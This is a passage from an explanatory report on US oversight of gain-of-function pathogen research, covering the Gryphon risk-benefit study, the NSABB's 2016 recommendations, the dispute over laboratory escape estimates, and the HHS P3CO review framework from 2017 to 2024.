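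To assess the risk from published information, Gryphon asked whether someone could use each type of result to cause more harm than a natural virus would, and whether anyone had already published a method. If a method was already published, Gryphon treated the risk as already incurred and attributed none of it to future research. On this basis, little information risk remained for flu. More remained for coronaviruses, though a lack of suitable laboratory models held that research back.

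This test captures what new work adds, but it has two problems. First, a simpler method can increase the danger even after someone has published a difficult one. Gryphon did consider how simple the methods were, and noted that some of the published ones required skill in molecular biology. Second, past decisions to publish lower the measured risk of future ones. In 2012 the board debated whether the H5N1 papers would help an attacker, and by 2016 those papers were part of the literature that made further flu research look harmless. The working group agreed that the information risk appeared small, but warned that scientific advances could change that.

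### Benefits and substitutes

To assess benefits, Gryphon collected every argument for and against gain-of-function research that it could find in the literature, contacted the people who made them, and tried to confirm or refute each one. It also interviewed researchers and people who might use the results. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) include sections for people in disease surveillance and public health policy. For each claimed benefit, Gryphon asked whether a safer approach could provide it too.

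For some benefits, gain-of-function research had no good substitute. Experiments that make flu viruses grow better were essential for producing enough effective vaccine. They were also the only way to improve production in the near term, which would mean better seasonal vaccines and faster supplies in a pandemic. Gryphon judged that experiments testing whether viruses can become resistant to new antiviral drugs were critical for developing the drugs and getting regulatory approval. For coronaviruses, researchers had to adapt the viruses to laboratory animals to study the disease and test treatments.

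Other benefits had partial substitutes. Researchers can study how coronaviruses cross between species without enhancing them, though Gryphon thought that gain-of-function approaches added something unique. The most contested benefit came from the H5N1 experiments, whose supporters had claimed that knowing which changes make bird flu transmissible helps officials judge which strains threaten people. Gryphon found that gain-of-function results inform these judgements and the choice of strains for vaccines prepared in advance, but that other data contribute more. The results help most when a virus has only just emerged. The working group added that surveillance would need other advances before this benefit could be fully realised, and noted that the claim had strong proponents and critics.

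Setting these findings beside the risk findings shows where the real disagreement was.

| Virus | Changes that raised risk most | Benefits without a good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | Transmissibility, virulence, evasion of immunity | Vaccine production, drug development |
| Pandemic flu | None greatly, against the 1918 strain | Few |
| Bird flu | Transmissibility between people | Disputed value for surveillance |
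| SARS and MERS viruses | Transmissibility between people | Animal models, drug development |

The clearest unique benefits came mostly from work that the working group did not consider significantly risky, such as improving the growth of weakened vaccine strains or adapting human viruses to laboratory animals. A funder can support such work without knowing how often laboratory accidents happen. The largest increases in risk came from making bird flu and coronaviruses more transmissible, though Casagrande thought this was not yet feasible for coronaviruses. That left bird flu experiments like those that had started the controversy. Their risk could be large, and their benefit depended on how well surveillance systems would use the results.

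This narrowing, probably the study's main achievement, turned a quarrel about a whole field into one about a small set of experiments.

### Two scales

For that small set, Gryphon could not determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks. To compare them, a funder would have needed the expected deaths from a year of the research and the expected deaths that its results would prevent. Gryphon instead gave the risk as a multiple of the natural strain's unknown risk (for example, ten times that risk) and listed uses for the research, such as helping to inform pre-pandemic vaccine decisions.

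The working group noted that Gryphon had not estimated the likelihood or size of any benefit, and concluded that the risks and benefits of a proposed project could not be compared directly. It would have appreciated some attempt to quantify the benefits, but acknowledged that the assessment might be the best possible with the available information and tools. It also thought that Gryphon had examined the risks of the alternatives less thoroughly than their benefits, and had not always made clear how reliable its interview evidence was.

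Accident reports from laboratories and measurements of how often particular procedures go wrong could have filled part of the gap. Better records would not reveal the probability of a future terrorist attack. Estimating the benefits would also have meant predicting what health agencies would do with a discovery, the question that had divided the board over Fouchier's paper in 2012.

### Selgelid's ethical analysis

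Even if the risks and benefits were measured in the same units, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and on whose behalf. NIH asked Selgelid to review the ethical literature and propose a framework for such decisions. He delivered his analysis in December 2015.

Selgelid's framework has eight dimensions: the importance of the research question, the balance of expected benefits over risks, how far researchers have minimised the risks, how manageable the remaining risks are, whether benefits and burdens fall fairly, whether the decision has democratic legitimacy, the quality of the evidence, and the degree of international engagement. A study can do better or worse on each, and none is a condition that it must meet. Under the framework, studies fall on a spectrum from acceptable to unacceptable with no sharp line between them, and funders should support work as close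 as possible to the acceptable end.

This describes the ethics well, since most of the considerations come in degrees. It is less helpful to an official who has to approve or reject a grant, because it does not specify how much strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another.

The working group drew on Selgelid's analysis when it chose its own list of values. Members of the public cannot each consent to the risk of a pandemic, so the group thought that representative and publicly accountable decision-making might have to replace individual consent. Fairness had to apply worldwide because a pandemic would spread beyond the country that funded the research. Scientific freedom protected researchers from unnecessary interference but did not entitle them to public funding.

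The group also compared general rules for deciding under uncertainty. Choosing the option with the best possible outcome would ignore risk, and choosing the one with the least bad worst case would rule out most new technology. Maximising expected benefit requires probabilities that nobody had. The group combined several approaches and particularly favoured one it associated with the FDA, in which officials allow an activity under conditions, monitor the results and revise the rules.

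### Gain-of-function research of concern

The full board adopted the report unanimously on 24 May 2016. Its central proposal was an extra review, before funding, for a category it called "gain-of-function research of concern". This means research that can be reasonably anticipated to generate a pathogen with two attributes:

1. It is likely to be highly transmissible, and capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people.
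2. It is likely to be highly virulent, and to cause significant illness or death in people.

The spread counts as uncontrollable if there would be few ways to stop it other than isolation or quarantine, for example because people lack immunity or because there would not be enough drugs and vaccines available worldwide. An experiment can fall into the category by adding one attribute to a natural pathogen that already has the other, or through a series of steps that ends with both. The board expected surveillance, studies of circulating pathogens and vaccine production to fall outside the category.

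The 2014 pause applied to only three kinds of virus, but enhancing either transmissibility or virulence was enough to trigger it. The new definition covers any pathogen and requires the end product to have both attributes. This matches Gryphon's finding that the combination makes a modified flu strain exceptionally dangerous. But the board did not adopt Gryphon's 5% fatality rate or any other number, so reviewers must decide for themselves what "highly virulent" means.

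The definition also depends on the resulting pathogen, not on how much riskier the experiment makes it. This avoids having to choose a comparator, but Corey Meyer of Gryphon pointed out at the May meeting that it could capture trivial changes to an already dangerous virus, such as adding a marker gene to the SARS virus. The board replied that it meant to capture enhanced pandemic potential, and left individual cases to institutions and agencies. Casagrande also objected that the draft did not fit well with his study's findings about experiments on immune evasion. The working group had listed immune evasion among the riskiest traits for seasonal flu, while treating the routine studies that guide vaccine selection as low-risk.

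A project in the category would qualify for funding only if it met all eight of the board's principles:

1. Peer reviewers judge it scientifically valuable, with a high impact on its field.
2. The pathogen could arise by natural processes.
3. The potential risks are justified by comparison with the potential benefits to society.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
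5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and respond to accidents.
6. The researchers expect to share the results broadly, within the law.
7. The funding arrangement allows for continuing oversight and management of the risks.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Unlike Selgelid's dimensions, these principles are conditions, so great scientific value cannot compensate for an unsafe laboratory. This lets a panel reject a project on whichever ground is easiest to establish. If a safer method exists, for instance, the panel does not have to estimate the probability of a pandemic. Approving a project is harder, because the third principle requires the panel to make the comparison that Gryphon had been unable to make. Reviewers of a single proposal would at least know the laboratory, the virus and the alternatives in detail, but they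 would have no better accident rates than Gryphon had.

The requirement that a pathogen could arise naturally reflects the main argument for the research, that it prepares people for outbreaks that might happen anyway. The board's example of work that should not go ahead was combining traits from unrelated microbes in a way that is highly unlikely to occur in nature. But it admitted that it is difficult to predict which pathogens will emerge.

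The draft of the fourth principle left it unclear whether an alternative had to answer the same question or only a similar one, and at the meeting the board chose the same question. This probably makes the principle easier to satisfy. A researcher who asks whether a particular virus could become transmissible can argue that only making it transmissible would answer the question, even if a safer experiment would tell health officials nearly as much.

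The board proposed that researchers and their institutions flag relevant proposals and that the funding agency check them. A department-level panel with expertise in science, security, law and ethics would then apply the principles. The agency would make the final decision and attach conditions. The board did not list banned experiments because it thought principles would adapt better to new science. It wanted an advisory body to review the system periodically, and asked the government to consider extending oversight to privately funded research.

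It also recommended that the government consider collecting data on laboratory accidents, and added near misses at the May meeting after Ritterson suggested it. Gryphon had to work with ratios because it lacked data, and these records would have helped to fill that gap. The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017.

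## The dispute over how often a pandemic pathogen would escape a laboratory

Gryphon relied on ratios because the accident records were too thin to support absolute figures, but other researchers had already published such figures. In December 2014, two months into the funding pause, Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security published *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They estimated that a year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The following month, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier used the same accident records to calculate that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

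Both estimates follow the same formula:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = (chance that a worker is infected) × (chance that the infection starts a pandemic) × (deaths in the pandemic)

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

### The higher estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of infection from reports that US laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. The reports concern "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, count 639 reports of releases in those years, including 11 infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. Four of the 11 happened in biosafety level 3 laboratories. The registered laboratories operated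 for 2,044 laboratory-years in total, and dividing 4 by 2,044 gives about 0.2% per laboratory-year. This is a minimum because the 2,044 includes laboratories at other levels, as the CDC had not published separate figures for level 3.

A second source gave a higher rate. Laboratories run by Anthony Fauci's institute at NIH recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work between 1982 and 2003, or about one infection per 100 full-time workers per year.

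Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5% to 60%, drawn from simple models, for the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. A more detailed simulation by Merler's group gave 10% to 20%. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among recorded human cases of H5N1, and the 1% figure represents a greatly weakened virus.

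The CDC-based infection rate gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The other inputs imply that a pandemic would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby give the lower figure as 2 million, which appears to be an error, because their result of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year requires about 20 million.

They wrote that their estimate might be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with stronger protections than ordinary biosafety level 3, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because it counted only deaths and some countries have laxer standards than the United States. They called the calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge the numbers.

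### Fouchier's chain of safeguards

Fouchier objected that historical averages do not account for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. Staff there handle the virus only through gloves built into the front of airtight, negative-pressure cabinets. They work in pairs when handling animals and are all vaccinated against the H5N1 strain they study. Anyone exposed takes antiviral drugs immediately and goes into quarantine.

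He assigned a number to each precaution and multiplied them. The table starts from Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, using the 60% chance of spread, and applies his changes one at a time. It gives each contribution in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the contributions can be added.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Orders of magnitude | Years per pandemic, one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
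| (Starting point) | | | 850 |
| Count only virus infections: none seen, so fewer than one | 4 | 0.6 | 3,400 |
| Count 10 workers, not the average of 34 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | 1.0 | 120,000 |
| Vaccine prevents infection | 2.9 | 0.5 | 330,000 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 million |
| Vaccine and drugs reduce the virus an infected worker sheds | 100 | 2.0 | 170 million |
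| Quarantine reduces contacts | 100 | 2.0 | 17 billion |
| Virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | 0.3 | 33 billion |

The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic therefore differ by a factor of about 40 million, or 7.6 orders of magnitude. The assumptions that treatment and quarantine would each cut the chance of spread a hundredfold account for four of those orders of magnitude, and the tenfold allowance for containment accounts for another. Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figure existed for the effect of individual safety measures, and described his numbers as conservative.

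### Testing the factors

Fouchier started from a lower infection rate because none of the 11 infections involved a virus. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had dropped the bacterial infections from the count but kept the bacterial laboratories in the denominator. They also pointed out that seeing no events does not show that the rate is below one event per period observed. If the true rate is p per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is 3/n. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years in the denominator, that limit is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

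They also thought Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the infected workers in the historical record would already have had them. No licensed vaccine existed for some bird flu subtypes. They judged that vaccination and prompt treatment would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They agreed that assessors should make some allowance for the cabinets and training, but called the factor of ten arbitrary.

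A more fundamental problem is that multiplying the factors treats the safeguards as independent. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so if nobody does, both fail together. Suppose a fraction u of infections goes unnoticed, and the safeguards make the rest F times less likely to spread. The overall risk then falls by a factor of

1 / (u + (1 − u)/F)

If F is 10,000, as Fouchier assumed, and u is 5%, the risk falls only about twentyfold. A u of 5% is plausible, since Lipsitch and Inglesby note that roughly 5% to 15% of infections escaped detection in Merler's simulation. Fouchier's electronic monitoring might miss fewer, but u would have to be around 0.01% for the combined factor to come anywhere near 10,000.

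Replacing 10,000 with 20 and leaving the rest of his calculation unchanged shortens the interval from 33 billion years to about 67 million. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for deaths, that raises the expected toll from one death every 20 years to 24 a year.

Later modelling also suggests that isolating workers achieves less than Fouchier assumed. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a virus like the original COVID-19 strain among 20 laboratory workers and 980 people around them, starting with one infected worker. Without routine testing, the outbreak reached 50 people in 42% of the runs. Testing every worker five times a week, with 80% sensitivity and a one-day delay before isolation, cut that to 12%, a 3.5-fold reduction. Quarantine straight after a known exposure should work better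 than waiting for a positive test, and a bird flu virus may spread less well than COVID-19. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would require quarantine to work with almost no failures.

Some accidents also happen outside the protected laboratory. In three CDC incidents publicised in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of level 3 containment, believing it was harmless or not knowing it was contaminated with a dangerous flu virus. The sending laboratory's precautions could not protect people in the receiving laboratory.

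An earlier US government assessment had similar problems. The Department of Homeland Security first estimated a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape from a planned laboratory in Kansas and cause an infection within 50 years, then lowered the estimate by a factor of more than 600, to 0.11%. As Klotz and Sylvester (2014) recount in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, a National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and for mishandling the dependencies between failures.

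### Whether the virus would be dangerous in people

Fouchier also thought that Lipsitch and Inglesby had exaggerated the likely death toll. He argued that his viruses were adapted to ferrets, and that adapting a virus to one host often weakens it in others. He cited the ferrets that had survived airborne infection and the dispute over H5N1's true fatality rate, but gave no figure of his own.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that only six ferrets had caught the virus through the air. All six survived, which is statistically consistent with a fatality rate as high as 46%. When researchers put the virus directly into the windpipe, the modified and natural strains each killed all six animals that received it.

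Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that doubts about whether ferret results predict human disease weaken the case for the research. In their example, only a quarter of the strains made this way are dangerous in people, so the risk of the experiments falls to a quarter of the original estimate. But if health agencies use the results to decide which natural strains to worry about, at best they will be wrong three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that this might cancel the public health benefit, which seems too strong. A warning sign that is right a quarter of the time could be very useful if hardly any other strains are dangerous. But the general point is sound, and a funder should make the same assumption about how well ferret results predict human disease when counting the benefits as when counting the risks.

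Fouchier had a better argument when he compared the risk with that of natural pandemics. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, and that annual chance of roughly 3% is about 30 to 300 times what Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for one laboratory. However, at their upper estimate, about 30 such laboratories would double the frequency of pandemics, and their figures include the possibility of a virus far more lethal than past pandemic strains.

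### Klotz's estimates

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought that assessors should count every laboratory doing the work, over all the years it continues. If each laboratory has a chance p of an infection per year, the chance of at least one among n laboratories in y years is

1 − (1 − p)^(ny)

Using the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester calculated an 18% chance that an infection would escape into the community from ten laboratories over ten years. Their worst case put the chance of a pandemic at 27%, but that figure is much less reliable because it uses the escape rate from the first Kansas assessment, which concerned a livestock disease.

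Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, then recalculated the risk using Fouchier's own infection rate of one per million laboratory-years. Across 30 laboratories and ten years, this gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. The expected toll is 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He remarked that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that many expected deaths.

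Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that just over a handful of laboratories did such work, not 30. But the number of laboratories hardly affects the toll per laboratory. His objection to the 10% chance of spread matters far more, because he had put that chance at about 1 in 100,000. His figure lowers the toll from 14 deaths per laboratory-year to about one death per laboratory every 700 years. Klotz had accepted Fouchier's first factor and rejected his second, so the two were again disagreeing about whether treatment and quarantine would work.

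Fouchier conceded that the factor of ten for containment needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some subtypes, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He added that many of these concerns apply equally to natural pathogens. The exchange did little to narrow the estimates, but it clarified which measurements would help.

Klotz made similar objections to the biosafety chapter of the Gryphon study. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. It supposed that three might have gone unreported and calculated that accidents would start a global pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz called the three infections a guess and thought the true number was probably higher, because seasonal flu often causes no symptoms and a researcher who did fall ill would probably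 assume they had caught it outside the laboratory. He also complained that Gryphon had ignored the CDC's accident records and had not given sources for many of its numbers.

His criticism of intervals in years is persuasive. An interval much longer than a research programme makes an accident sound impossible, even when the consequences are large enough to matter. Klotz used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from bird flu that spreads through the air, in a laboratory with the safety of one studying SARS:

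- chance of an infection per laboratory-year: 0.15% × 0.03 = 0.0045%
- chance that it leads to a pandemic: 2% × 20% = 0.4%
- deaths in a pandemic that infects a quarter of the world and kills 5% of them: about 90 million

The chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, but the expected toll is 16 deaths a year.

Klotz also argued that the true figure was probably 50 times higher. Gryphon had multiplied the 2% chance that an infection causes a local outbreak by the 20% chance that the outbreak becomes a pandemic, and Klotz considered the first step unnecessary. His objection does not work as stated, because every pandemic that starts with one infected worker has to pass through a local outbreak. Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore correct if both are accurate. He needed to show that 2% is too low, which it may well be for a virus to which nobody has immunity.

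*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) interprets Gryphon's work as putting the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from US research at 0.002% to 0.1%. It doubles this range to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover other countries, reaching 0.016% to 0.8%. But Gryphon had only calculated how often misuse would have to occur to match the risk from accidents, so the doubling treats that threshold as an estimate of how often misuse would occur.

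### What the accident record contains

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories. Cohen and colleagues cite more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

The most alarming suspected escape is the H1N1 flu of 1977, which Klotz and Sylvester list as an escape. Virology Blog, which defends the ferret research, agrees that the virus probably came from a laboratory but sees no evidence of an accident, and suggests that researchers may have given it to volunteers in a clinical trial. If so, research can cause an epidemic, but we can learn little from the episode about how often containment fails. The blog also warns against counting every reported "incident" as a near-disaster, because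 laboratories have to log events such as computer crashes.

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, argued that better data were obtainable. They had worked on the Gryphon study, which identified human error as the main source of risk. In one scenario, they estimated that an exhaust fan was about 30 times less likely to fail than a person was to respond wrongly to the alarm. Yet the only error rates they found that had been measured in biological settings came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. They took the rest from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

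They proposed a national system for reporting incidents and near misses, modelled on the one US aviation adopted after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread across the industry. Aviation accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their early-1970s level, though other improvements must account for some of that. They also wanted research on how often people make particular mistakes and equipment and decontamination fail, and suggested $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the budget of Fauci's institute. They acknowledged that institutions fear bad publicity and that nobody had agreed which incidents to report.

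Direct observation could never confirm a rate as low as Fouchier's. By the rule of three, showing that infections happen less than once per million laboratory-years would take 3 million laboratory-years without an infection. The United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, according to Merler and colleagues, so monitoring all of them would take about 2,200 years. An assessor could instead build an estimate from spills, torn gloves and ignored alarms, which are common enough to count, but would also need data on how often several failures happen together.

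Progress since 2017 has been limited. The White House's policy guidance of January 2017 did not take up the proposed database, and the Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that no single repository of incidents existed. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were at least several thousand level 3 laboratories worldwide, but that nobody knew how many. They also wrote that routinely testing the workers for infection was not standard practice. They cite a later estimate by Klotz of 0.003 releases per laboratory per year, or 0.3%, based on releases reported between 2003 and 2017. This is close to the 2014 estimate of 0.2%, but it comes from similar records, so it is not much of an independent check.

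### What a decision-maker can do with the estimates

A funder cannot sensibly pick a figure midway between 850 years and 33 billion, because the higher risk dominates the weighted average, as in the invented example at the start. If a funder is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 deaths, the expected toll is still 20 deaths per laboratory-year. To get it below one, the funder would have to give the 2,000 figure less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. Fouchier's letters don't justify that much confidence in his estimate, because he assumed his largest factors without measuring them.

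This reasoning would let anyone win an argument by inventing a large enough number, so the higher estimate needs evidence too. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on data from real infections, but with bacteria, and on the assumption that a ferret-adapted virus would spread among people. An official who thought that only one such strain in 100 would do so should cut the estimate from 2,000 deaths to 20, which is still too many to ignore.

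The estimates are therefore good enough to reject the claim that the risk is negligible and to justify paying to test workers for infection. In Cohen and colleagues' model, even one test a week cut the chance of a large outbreak by 29% to 52%. But the estimates cannot show that a particular experiment is unjustified, because nobody has put its benefits in comparable terms. Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested asking what the same money would achieve if spent on other flu research, vaccines or surveillance. Most of these alternatives carry little or no pandemic risk, so the funder need only ask whether the dangerous experiment offers enough extra benefit to justify its extra risk.

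Gryphon's ratios do not depend on the unknown accident rate, so they cannot settle this dispute, which is mostly about how well particular laboratories prevent and contain accidents. The ratios are also least useful for the most contested experiments, those on bird flu. Natural bird flu hardly spreads between people, so its chance of causing a pandemic after an accident is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can make the ratio almost any size.

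In February 2016 Casagrande showed how to apply the ratios to a proposal. Altering a recently circulating seasonal flu strain so that existing immunity no longer recognises it might make a laboratory escape two to three times as likely and increase the resulting deaths tenfold, which would raise the risk 20- to 30-fold. He thought this increase justified stronger precautions than the natural strain needs, but he did not think it could show whether to fund the work.

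The natural strain used for comparison can also change. Once Gryphon accounted for immunity from the 2009 flu pandemic, the 1957 pandemic virus replaced the 1918 virus as the riskiest natural strain. Casagrande concluded that comparison with any particular strain was arbitrary. He wanted policymakers to set the highest tolerable risk for each containment level, whichever pathogen a laboratory studied, and thought much of the dispute came from disagreement about that limit. Better accident data would show whether a laboratory met the limit, but policymakers would still have to choose it.

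## Case-by-case review under the P3CO framework, 2017–2024

In January 2017 the White House asked every department that funded pathogen research to set up its own review of the most dangerous proposals, under a system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Only HHS responded. It issued its framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the three-year funding pause at the same time. By the end of 2024 HHS had reviewed four projects.

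### What counted as an enhanced pathogen

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, the NSABB's two attributes. An "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

The framework excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, so a laboratory could study a natural pandemic strain without extra review. It also exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and work to develop or produce vaccines, such as making strains that grow faster.

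These exemptions broadly fit Gryphon's finding that the clearest benefits came from fairly safe work. But they depended on a study's purpose rather than the virus it produced. If a vaccine developer and a basic researcher had each proposed making the same dangerous virus, only the basic researcher's proposal would have needed review.

### From proposal to decision

The NSABB had wanted researchers and their institutions to flag relevant proposals, but HHS gave that job to the funding agency.

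1. A researcher applied for a grant, and independent experts judged its scientific merit.
2. The agency's staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they had to refer it to HHS. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that Fauci led until 2022, a programme officer looked first and a committee then decided.
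3. HHS convened a panel with expertise in fields such as virology, biosafety, security, law and ethics. The agency supplied a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. The panel applied eight criteria and recommended funding, funding with changes, or refusal. A project that failed any criterion was to receive a recommendation of refusal.
5. The agency made the final decision. It did not have to follow the panel's advice, but it had to report its decision to HHS and the White House and enforce any conditions.

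The criteria largely repeated the NSABB's eight principles, including the requirements that the benefits justify the risks and that no safer, equally effective method exist. HHS gave no scale or threshold for comparing risks with benefits.

HHS changed one principle, replacing the NSABB's requirement that the pathogen could arise by natural processes with a requirement that it be a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic". Read literally, the new requirement is an odd safeguard, because a virus that could never arise in nature might still cause a pandemic by escaping from a laboratory.

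### Four referrals

HHS lists every project that the panel reviewed.

| Project | Referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | NIAID released the funds in 2019, with conditions |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | NIAID released the funds in 2019, with conditions |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | NIAID funded only the parts without enhanced pathogens |
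| Undisclosed, mostly enhanced-pathogen work | 2024 | NIAID funded nothing |

Both projects referred in 2018 had passed peer review in 2013, and NIH was already funding them when the 2014 pause stopped their gain-of-function experiments. The panel found that no safer method could answer the same questions and recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. So NIH had already chosen, before the pause, to support all the enhanced-pathogen work that HHS ever approved under the framework.

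Accounts of the 2019 referral differ. HHS states that the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the panel found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after a revision removed the enhanced pathogens. Both accounts may describe the same advice, since a panel can reject work as proposed but accept it with changes. But they give different impressions of how strict the panel was, and outsiders cannot check because HHS has not published the deliberations.

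### The funder as gatekeeper

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight and found shortcomings in two, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. The panel could review only research that a funding agency referred to it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some might read the phrase as more likely than not and others as certain.

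NIH officials replied that the criteria were well defined. HHS and CDC officials acknowledged that more clarity would help, and NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the framework was not clear enough. The guidance also shows that NIAID was at least trying to err toward referring too many cases.

GAO noted that NIAID had a separate committee to decide on referrals and did not list the funder's independence as a shortcoming, though the committee belonged to the institute that wanted to fund the work. Gerald Parker, who co-chaired the NSABB working group that reviewed the framework, wanted Congress to create an authority outside the funding departments. In his Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2024), he pointed to the United Kingdom, which places biosafety oversight in a department that neither funds life-science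 research nor runs laboratories.

Critics also objected that the panel's advice was not binding. HHS officials said that, according to the National Security Council, only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions. This seems to have mattered little in practice. GAO found that the conditions NIAID attached to the two approved projects matched the panel's recommendations, and there is no known case of NIAID funding work that the panel opposed. The problem with gatekeeping was mostly that some proposals never reached the panel.

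### Closed deliberations

HHS did not disclose who sat on the panel, what qualifications they had, or how they applied the criteria. GAO therefore could not judge whether the panel had enough technical expertise. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had criticised the secrecy in the *Washington Post* in 2019, and in early 2020 the government asked the NSABB to look at transparency, but the pandemic soon disrupted that work.

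Officials gave several reasons for confidentiality. Staff publicly associated with gain-of-function research had received threats. Grant applications contain unpublished ideas that competitors could use, and reviewers may be more candid in private. The Congressional Research Service adds that disclosing a rejected proposal could harm a researcher's reputation and that describing a dangerous method could itself be a hazard.

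Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, thought the review was "appropriately rigorous". But she also called its timing a major weakness, because a review before funding is bound by the confidentiality of grant applications (Wolinetz 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). The same timing lets officials refuse a project or change its design.

There are strong objections to naming reviewers or publishing rejected applications, but they do not apply to describing the panel's expertise in general terms, or to publishing HHS's full reasons for approving the two bird flu projects once NIAID had funded them. The published explanation covers the lack of safer methods and mentions changes to the projects, but it does not show how the panel compared the risks with the benefits. NIH already publishes its selection criteria and scoring guidance for ordinary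 peer review.

### The narrow trigger

In February 2022 the government asked the NSABB to evaluate the framework. A government official told the board that the definitions were "precisely scoped", according to the minutes of the NSABB (2022). But the board's draft report of January 2023 found that the emphasis on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could cause reviewers to overlook some research, the Washington Examiner reported in *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

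Total deaths depend on how many people a virus infects as well as how often it kills them. A hypothetical virus that infected a quarter of the world's 8 billion people and killed 0.5% of them would cause 10 million deaths. A reviewer could reasonably doubt that a virus with that fatality rate was "highly virulent", and research to create it would then need no departmental review.

The board also recommended merging the framework with the separate policies on dual-use research. In an earlier draft, its working group acknowledged how much surveillance and vaccine work contributes to public health, and asked for a way to avoid unduly delaying urgent projects that came under review. The board approved its report with minor changes on 27 January 2023, and NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) announced on 6 March that the HHS secretary had received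 it.

The framework did not apply to research without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by Gryphon that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this private research involved enhanced pathogens.

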